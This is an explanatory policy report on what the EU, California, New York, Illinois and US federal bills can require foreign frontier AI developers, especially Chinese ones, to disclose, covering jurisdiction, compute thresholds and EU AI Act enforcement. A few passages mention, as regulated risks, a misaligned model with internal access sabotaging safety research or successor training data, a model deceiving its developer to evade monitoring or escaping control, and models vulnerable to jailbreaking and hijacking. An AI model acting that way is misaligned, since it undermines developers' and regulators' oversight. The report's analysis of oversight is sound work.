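# What regulators can see of AI developers abroad, including frontier models built in China

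## What disclosure rules ask for and how they reach a developer abroad

AI disclosure rules are laws that require the developer of a highly capable AI model to publish, or report to an authority, how it tested the model, what risks it found, how it protects the model from theft, and what incidents followed. The European Union, California and New York have passed such rules. A developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco can release a model that people in most countries can use or download the same day, but only governments whose laws apply to the developer can require it to disclose this information.

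Airbnb, the American lodging company, runs its customer service agent on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story that ChinaTechNews.com carried that November, officials in Washington have discussed requiring companies like Airbnb to disclose such use on their websites. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. If it became law, the public would learn from the disclosures where Qwen is used, but nothing about how Alibaba tested it.

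### Models and how they travel

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Some laws identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

Developers release models in two main ways. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers, study it and modify it, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) explains. The developer usually does not publish the training data, the software that prepares the data or the training code. A hosted model stays on servers that the developer controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API),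 which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Most of China's leading developers publish weights, while the leading American models are mostly hosted, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

A foreign government can order internet providers to block a hosted service, and the developer can withdraw the service itself, but neither step removes copies of weights that people have already downloaded. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, a 2025 paper, points out that developers can trivially move a model between jurisdictions, although the way they trained it may be lawful in one and unlawful in another.

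### Four kinds of information

The table sorts the facts a regulator may want about a foreign model by how much the regulator needs the developer's help to get them.

| Kind of information | Examples | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by the developer | System cards, safety frameworks, technical reports | Available to every government, as far as the developer publishes | The same |
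| Measurable by running the model | Skill at cyberattacks, refusal of harmful requests | Anyone with enough hardware can test it, with or without its safeguards | Testers depend on the developer's service and its terms |
| Estimable from outside | Training compute, chips, data centres | Estimates can draw on the model's visible size and structure | Estimates must rest on less direct evidence |
| Known only to the developer | Training data, unreleased models, incidents, security, internal deployment | Hidden | Hidden |

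Most lawmaking so far has focused on what developers publish. Developers release a system card with a model to report the model's tests, limits and safeguards. A safety framework describes how a company plans to handle severe risks across its models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus among American state bills and foreign rules that developers should have to write and publish such frameworks. California's SB 53 is typical in requiring them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists the law's main parts as published frameworks, mandatory reports of certain safety incidents and protection for company whistleblowers.

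If a model's weights are public, regulators can test it without needing a law. But tests show only what the testers managed to get out of the model, not what the developer knew before release or whether the company is already running a more capable version internally.

Outside estimates can indicate how large training runs are. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese runs stood at roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in October 2026, a fifth of the threshold in California's law. Such a figure helps a regulator guess which foreign models deserve attention, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone tested them.

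Facts that only the developer knows are the hardest to obtain, and internal deployment is probably the most important example. The term means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's development. Outsiders have no copy of an unreleased model to test. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that also includes publicly available models if the company gives them privileged work, such as AI research, producing training data or evaluating other models, because the danger comes from the work. A compromised or misaligned model with this kind of access could manipulate safety research, plant vulnerabilities in code or corrupt the data that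 trains its successor.

SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires a developer to describe how it has used its model, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues object that neither text specifies which facts about internal use developers must report. They also concede that an authority can hardly check any report without access to the internal models and the systems around them. They think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record can later be held against them, but this argument is strongest where a regulator or court can punish false statements.

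Direct access to a developer's models is one remedy. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, obtained access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the first cross-company assessment of the risks of deploying models internally. All four are American and took part voluntarily.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish the authority to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction) from the authority to enforce them (enforcement jurisdiction). The leading judgment is *Lotus* (1927), in which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided whether Turkey could try a French national over a collision on the high seas that had killed Turks aboard a Turkish vessel. In *Extraterritoriality*, Kamminga (2020) takes from it the principle that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a treaty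 or customary law permits it.

Writing rules for people abroad is much easier. Kamminga holds that a state needs a sufficient connection with the conduct it regulates. The court was less strict and left states "a wide measure of discretion", but he thinks state practice does not support so generous a reading. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* describes the test as a "genuine connection" and adds that customary law sets no order of priority between states that regulate the same conduct. A developer can therefore have duties under EU, Californian and Chinese law at once.

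The European Commission may demand test results from an AI company in Hangzhou if EU law covers the company, but it may not send officials to the company's offices to collect them unless China consents. Without that consent, it can only apply pressure inside the EU, such as a fine collected from the company's local assets or restrictions on the product's sale. A developer with no assets, staff or revenue in the EU risks little by ignoring the demand.

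The developer's home state may also resist. When the United States passed a law in 1996 to penalise foreign firms for dealing in property that Cuba had expropriated, other governments protested and adopted "blocking statutes" to counter it. Kamminga records that the United States eventually suspended enforcement.

### The connecting factors in use

A connecting factor is a fact that brings a developer under a particular law. Five are in use or under discussion for AI, and regulators can realistically get much more information through some than through others.

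A state has the strongest hold over a developer that has its seat there. International law has long accepted that a state may regulate its own nationals, including companies, and the state can usually enforce its rules on them because their staff and records are close at hand. It can also act before a model is released. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes an American example, an executive order of June 2026 that created a standing process for government review of frontier models before release.

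A second factor is placing a model on the market. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers providers that place general-purpose models on the Union market, wherever they are based. The Act's recitals list APIs and direct downloads among the ways to do this, so both hosted and open-weight models can qualify. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer that integrates its model into its own product on the Union market also counts as having placed the model there. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that it does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. Still, a company that keeps its newest model inside its offices in Beijing or Seattle has not placed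 that model on the Union market.

Rules based on use or effect in the territory reach further on paper. Under the "effects principle", a state may regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. American and European authorities have relied on it in competition cases, although Kamminga notes that states do not agree on its exact content. The AI Act includes a version of this rule for foreign providers and deployers of AI systems whose output is used in the Union. That clause refers to AI systems, meaning finished applications, not to models as such. In the United States, *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes California's AI laws as a group as applying based on where the user is, not where the company is registered. How far any one state statute extends depends on that state's own rules of interpretation.

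Lawmakers can also reach a developer abroad by requiring a local representative. Under the EU AI Act, a provider from outside the Union must appoint a person or firm inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking its obligations, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The requirement does not apply to models under a free and open-source licence with public weights, architecture and usage information, unless they present systemic risk. A representative gives the authorities a contact inside the Union, but no access to documents that the provider has never handed over.

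A state that has no authority over a developer may have authority over its suppliers or customers. The plan to make Airbnb disclose its use of Qwen works through a customer. Governments could also get information from suppliers of chips and rented computing power. The United States restricted exports of the most powerful training chips to China in October 2022, and a government that can forbid a sale could instead allow it with a reporting requirement. But information from suppliers is mostly about the scale of a training run, with very little about the model's behaviour.

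These disclosure rules do not reach every developer abroad. *Beyond Training* (2026), an analysis of how governments could regulate AI models in use, concludes that domestic rules bind foreign providers only when they sell into the territory or operate there.

### Which governments can learn about which developers

American and European authorities cannot use the location of a company's headquarters as grounds for regulating DeepSeek, Alibaba or others based in China. They can read what these companies publish and, where the weights are public, test the models on their own hardware. They cannot see unreleased models, security measures or internal use unless the company cooperates.

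China faces the same difficulty with American developers. It requires companies to file before offering a generative AI service to the public in China, but an American company that offers no such service does not have to file. China's position is worse in one respect, because most of the leading American models are hosted, so Chinese testers cannot examine their weights and must work through an interface that the developer controls.

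That advantage for foreign testers of Chinese models may shrink. In October 2026 China's commerce and technology ministries proposed requiring export licences for the weights of its largest and most capable models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that access through APIs, websites and apps would not be restricted. Chinese developers could then find it simpler to offer their best models abroad only as hosted services. This is far from certain, because the government also promised streamlined procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licensing, according to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026).

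Most other countries have no leverage over either group. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the European Union and nineteen countries, none of which hosts a frontier developer by the paper's definition. The working paper covers civilian instruments published by 30 July 2026, so it would miss any confidential arrangement between security services. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues coded 382 relevant provisions and found only 22 percent in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Eight have no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Existing duties tend to fall on firms that use AI, such as banks, and a bank can tell its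 supervisor how it uses a model but not how the developer trained it.

It is disputed whether these countries can benefit from the rules of larger markets. Schwab and colleagues report an argument by Christoph that an AI developer can sell the identical model everywhere while supplying full documentation in Europe and the minimum to other customers. Iradukunda has argued the opposite about the EU's code of practice, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and separate versions for each market would cost too much. Christoph's argument seems to concern documents, which a developer can supply in one market and withhold in another, while Iradukunda's seems to concern safeguards trained into the model, which go wherever the model goes. An official in Nairobi can read a safety framework that California requires a company to put on its website, but has no right to see the quarterly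 summary of internal risks that the same company sends to the state.

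## California, New York and Illinois and their size thresholds

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. New York and Illinois have since copied most of its definitions. None of the three laws exempts foreign companies. But all three leave out developers that have never used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, and according to available estimates, no developer in China has used that many.

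### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers) or other material modification. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls or that share an owner with it.

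Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. For smaller companies, the report is short and gives the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

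Large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they decide that a model is dangerous, how they protect unreleased weights, and how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The law sets no standards for the content. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that each company writes its own framework and must then follow it. Large developers send summaries of risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

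Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company that finds foreign spies have copied its model may have nothing to report. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

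Much of this information is not public. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, and California's public records law does not cover the incident reports or the internal-use summaries. The state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients.

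### What New York and Illinois changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The table compares the three laws. Where law firms' summaries of the enacted Illinois law do not cover a point, the table uses the engrossed text of SB 315, a version from before final passage.

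| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size thresholds | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; $500 million revenue for large developers | The same | The same |
| Territorial wording | None | Covers models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state | Only in the registration duty |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
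| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

Registration is the most important change for a company abroad. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's principal place of business, any offices in New York and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. American officials could learn something new about a private Chinese developer from that list alone. The Act does not require the contacts to live in New York or even in the United States, so it creates nothing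 like the EU's authorised representative.

New York's office may also send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. That phrase might be broad enough to include a foreign regulator, although the Act does not mention one.

Illinois added the audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the most significant difference between the three laws. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies. The developer must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. State officials can request the report, but their copy is also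 redacted.

The audit could help Illinois oversee developers abroad. Illinois can't send inspectors to an office in Beijing without China's consent, but an auditor hired by the company could go there as a private contractor. Chinese law might still restrict what the auditor may see or take out of the country, and a company that ignored the rest of the Act would presumably not hire an auditor either.

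### Reaching a company with no office in the state

SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a large enough model, with no mention of where that person is. Read literally, it covers a developer in Hangzhou that has never had a Californian customer. A court would probably read it more narrowly, because California's courts presume that a statute does not apply outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. Singer and Phillips-Robins write that the transparency report is due when a developer releases a model "in California", but the statute does not contain those words.

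California's claim to jurisdiction is strongest over a chatbot that people in Los Angeles can use. The claim is harder to make for open weights, but SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which fits a public download. It is weakest for a model that a company uses only inside its offices in China. The duty to report on internal use contains no geographical limit, but the presumption that a state's laws apply only within its borders would count heavily against California.

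New York's law applies based on where the model operates, regardless of where the company is. If a bank in Manhattan downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own servers, that model is arguably "operating" in New York even though its developer has done nothing there. The registration duty is narrower because it applies only to developers that themselves develop, deploy or operate the model in the state. Limiting the law to models in New York may also help the state defend it in court, because the US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate commerce outside its borders.

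Suppose a Chinese company did cross both thresholds and published nothing. California's attorney general would have to file a civil suit and show that the company was covered, using compute and revenue figures that the company might never have disclosed. The court would need jurisdiction over the company, which usually requires deliberate business contacts with the state. Court papers for a defendant in China go through China's Ministry of Justice under the Hague Service Convention, which lets a government refuse a request that it thinks would infringe its sovereignty or security.

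An attorney general who won a suit would still have to collect the penalty. Chinese courts are unlikely to collect it for an American state, so the money would have to come from assets in the United States, such as bank accounts or payments that American customers owe the company. Alibaba is exposed because it sells cloud services in the United States and has shares listed in New York, but a company that only gives its weights away may have no American assets to collect from.

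The penalties are small for a large developer. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold above which a developer counts as large. New York and Illinois can also charge $1,000 for each day a developer goes unregistered, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the cost of running the scheme. None of the three laws expressly lets officials block a model whose developer has failed to file.

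### The compute threshold in numbers

Outsiders can estimate training compute with a simple formula. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training software performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

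The formula uses active parameters because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek-V3, its December 2024 model. Multiplying the two figures together, then by six, gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The threshold in the three state laws is about 30 times higher.

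A somewhat larger model, with 50 billion active parameters, would reach the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations after training on about 33 trillion tokens. To reach the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, it would need about 333 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. A developer using 30 trillion tokens could instead cross the American threshold by building a model with roughly 560 billion active parameters, 15 times as many as V3 has.

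If Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the largest Chinese training runs is right, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, were trained with a fifth of the state threshold or less.

These figures are rough. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but the number of training tokens is the developer's own claim. The formula also omits some of the compute used to process long texts. Most seriously, the estimates cover only pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, while the state laws also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

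This gap makes no difference for DeepSeek-V3, since DeepSeek would have had to use about 29 times the pre-training compute in later training to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A model pre-trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need four times its pre-training compute in later training. That is still a lot, but it is more plausible now that developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. A Chinese model could therefore cross the threshold without outsiders noticing, particularly if Epoch AI's estimate leaves out some of the later training.

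The statutes are also vague about which computation to count. During reinforcement learning a model generates large numbers of trial answers, and SB 53 does not specify whether that computation is part of the total. None of the three definitions mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On a natural reading, the computation that another company used to build the stronger model does not count.

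### Capable models below the threshold

Soon after SB 53 passed, Singer and Phillips-Robins observed in an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment that the law would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, even though CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American models. (Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safeguards; hijacking means slipping it instructions that its user did not give.) They give no compute figure for DeepSeek, but its 2025 models were built on V3, which puts them far below the law's compute threshold.

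They also point out that the law provides for this problem by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. This seems a weak answer for Chinese models. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass. It must also keep the law aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As American training runs grow, that could be a reason to raise the threshold, which would put Chinese models even further below it.

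The department must also consider whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered, and this instruction may help more. Outsiders can run capability tests on an open-weight model but have to trust the developer's figure for its token count, so the instruction could favour a definition based partly on test results. The legislature also acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

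A large frontier developer must also have revenue above $500 million, which Alibaba far exceeds. DeepSeek is harder to place because it is privately held, but revenue from High-Flyer, a hedge fund also founded by Liang Wenfeng, would count if he controls both companies. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold would still have to produce the short transparency report and incident reports. In all three states, however, the civil penalties for missing reports apply only to large frontier developers, so a Chinese start-up in this position could ignore these duties without risking a fine.

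There appears to be no public record of a Chinese or other foreign developer filing or publishing a document specifically to comply with these laws. This is little evidence of whether these companies would be willing to comply, since the laws have probably not covered them. Covered developers must register in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027, and each state must publish a list of those that have filed. Those lists should provide the first official indication of whether any foreign company considers itself covered.

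### Federal bills

Congress could avoid some of the difficulties states face, because it has express power over foreign commerce. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and the largest of them to hire licensed outside verifiers. The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) refers to models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", a description that would fit a Chinese model offered to American users.

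The proposed federal FRONTIER Act starts from the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so at first it would probably miss the same Chinese models. But federal officials could adjust the figure by rule, without waiting for Congress to amend the law (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). The financial test also differs from the states'. A developer would count as large if it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). This test can cover developers that spend heavily before they earn much, though American officials would find it difficult to check a private Chinese company's spending.

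Anthropic has circulated a competing draft in Congress. The policy framework behind it would apply to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget is above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Here too, a company with little revenue could be covered because of its spending.

A draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, deals with foreign developers more directly. Its table of contents lists a subtitle on registering foreign AI developers, with sections on a registered agent, enforcement and a public registry. The subtitle is in the draft's part on liability for harmful AI products, so the agent's main job would probably be to receive lawsuits. That would remove the problem of serving papers in China but would not by itself give regulators any test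 results.

A Senate draft would override state AI laws and allow the federal government to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Another Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November 2026 and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only state laws less strict than its own rules, and would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month, but divided government leaves the scope and timing of any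 law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

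## The European Union and disclosure as a condition of market access

The EU's AI Act differs from the American state laws in two ways that matter for Chinese developers. Its compute threshold for the most capable models is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's, so it probably covers the largest Chinese models. It also lets officials keep a model off the market if the developer breaks the rules. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Later that month, it sent its first formal questions to developers, including some in China.

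### Duties that come with the EU market

The rules apply to any company, in the EU or abroad, that places a general-purpose model on the EU market under its own name. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and the model can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, is far above that threshold.

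*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, gives every provider four duties. The provider must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Only the summary has to be public, so researchers and foreign governments see little of what the Act requires developers to document.

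Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate their models, partly through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and assess and reduce the risks the models create for the Union. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the machines they run on.

Open-source models get a partial exemption, which disappears if the model presents systemic risk.

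| Duty | Hosted or other closed model | Free and open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Authorised representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
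| Evaluation, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer may not charge for it. A Chinese licence that requires payment from large commercial users would probably fail this test.

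The Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency that open models already provide. This is only partly convincing, because weights let outsiders run a model but contain no test results or account of the training, which the exempted documentation would have covered. Below the systemic-risk threshold, the AI Office can therefore demand less documentation from a Chinese company that gives its model away than from a French start-up that sells access to a similar one.

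### Systemic risk by compute or by designation

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total. DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of that. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs took about twice the threshold, so their developers would have to give the Commission everything in the table's last column even if they publish the weights.

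A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* notes, citing the Act's recitals, that developers usually know early because they have to allocate computing power for a large training run in advance. The Commission could therefore learn of a model intended for sale in Europe before its training is finished, which no outside test makes possible.

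But this duty depends on the developer's own count of its training compute. An outside estimate that puts a model at twice the threshold could easily be wrong by enough that the model is actually below it. A provider can also accept that its model is over the threshold but argue that it does not match the most advanced models. The extra duties still apply until the Commission accepts that argument.

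The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The criteria include the model's size, its training data and its number of registered users. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Pinsent Masons in 2025 that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He added that the Commission should supplement the threshold with measures of capability. Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider DeepSeek for designation.

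Designation suits open-weight models well, because the Commission can measure on its own computers what a Chinese model is able to do.

### The authorised representative

A provider from outside the EU appoints its representative by written mandate, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The mandate must allow the AI Office to address the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it. The Commission can then write to an office in Dublin or Berlin without going through China's Ministry of Justice, as California would have to.

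According to Friedl's analysis for the law firm Taylor Wessing, the representative must be able to verify that the provider has met its obligations, including model evaluations and adversarial testing, which can require access to a wide range of internal documents. It must also cooperate when authorities act against a product that someone else has built on the model. Friedl argues that the Act allows fines against representatives themselves. If he is right, a careful firm would want to see a Chinese client's test records before it took the job, and would resign if the client refused to show them. Since the firm has to tell the AI Office why it resigned, the Commission would learn something even if the appointment failed.

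Outsiders cannot easily tell which Chinese developers have appointed a representative, because Article 54 requires the representative to show its mandate to the AI Office on request but does not require anyone to publish it. A developer that needs a representative and has none is breaking the Act, and the Commission could restrict its model for that reason alone.

### From a request to a fine

According to Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, the AI Office says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and turns to formal powers if these do not settle its concerns.

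The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, a request can cover the documentation that the provider had to draw up under Articles 53 and 55 and any additional information the Commission needs to judge compliance. The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to send such a request.

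If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the Commission to demand access to the model through an API, and to its weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the full access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did.

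For a hosted model, this is far more access than an outside tester normally gets. For an open-weight model, the Commission already has the weights, so the main gains would be the source code and a close look at the developer's own hosted service. The power works only if the developer complies, but it partly avoids the rule that officials may not investigate on another state's territory without consent, because the developer opens the connection and the testers can stay in Brussels.

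*Article 93* also allows the European Commission to ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation allows it to impose interim measures that keep a model off the market if it finds at first sight that the provider has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health.

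The last step is a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million, which may well include some of the Chinese start-ups. A company with turnover of €100 billion could owe up to €3 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California.

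Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow it at least 21 days to reply. A Chinese company would have to answer in an official EU language and translate any Chinese documents it attached.

### Models from before August 2025

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, would be in this group.

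Later versions of the same model may also get the extra time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it reads the Act, though they do not bind the courts. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, they treat everything a provider does after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's life cycle. DeepSeek could argue that any version it built on V3 shares V3's extra time, even if it released that version after August 2025, but it could not argue this for a model with a new pre-training run. A company that received questions in August 2026 might therefore have been entitled to answer that its older models did not yet have to comply.

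### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as a representative for model providers. A legal note on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, gives the date as 29 August. That cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

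Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that one set of questions concerned safety and security. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Testing a model would not reveal most of this information. The Commission sent the requests a few weeks after a series of security incidents at large AI companies, including one that OpenAI had reported to the EU under the Act.

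Some of the questions fit open-weight developers poorly. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot monitor what people do with copies on their own computers, and theft is a concern mainly for the models it has not released. The company's honest answers might be short, but the Commission would at least learn how it protects those unreleased models.

The other set, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had not published the required training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

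Reports differ on how many companies received questions. Virkkunen told the Polish broadcaster TVN24 that about ten companies with the most advanced models received safety questions and about twenty received copyright questions (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Euractiv puts the copyright group alone at more than 30. A Reuters story from October, published by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), gives more than 30 for the safety questions. Virkkunen's figures add up to about 30, so "more than 30" is probably the total for both groups.

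She confirmed to TVN24 that OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China were among the recipients, and told Reuters that Chinese start-ups had received requests. Neither interview names a Chinese company or specifies which questions the Chinese companies got, so it is unclear which group they were in. Being in the smaller group would mean that the Commission counts a company's models among the world's most advanced, and Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Companies in the larger group were there only because they had neglected their training-data summary or ignored earlier letters.

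The list of recipients also does not include every developer under supervision. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

In October, Virkkunen told Reuters that she was assessing the responses. In its story, Reuters did not report whether any had come from China. No Chinese developer appears to have announced that it received a request, how it answered or whom it has appointed as its representative.

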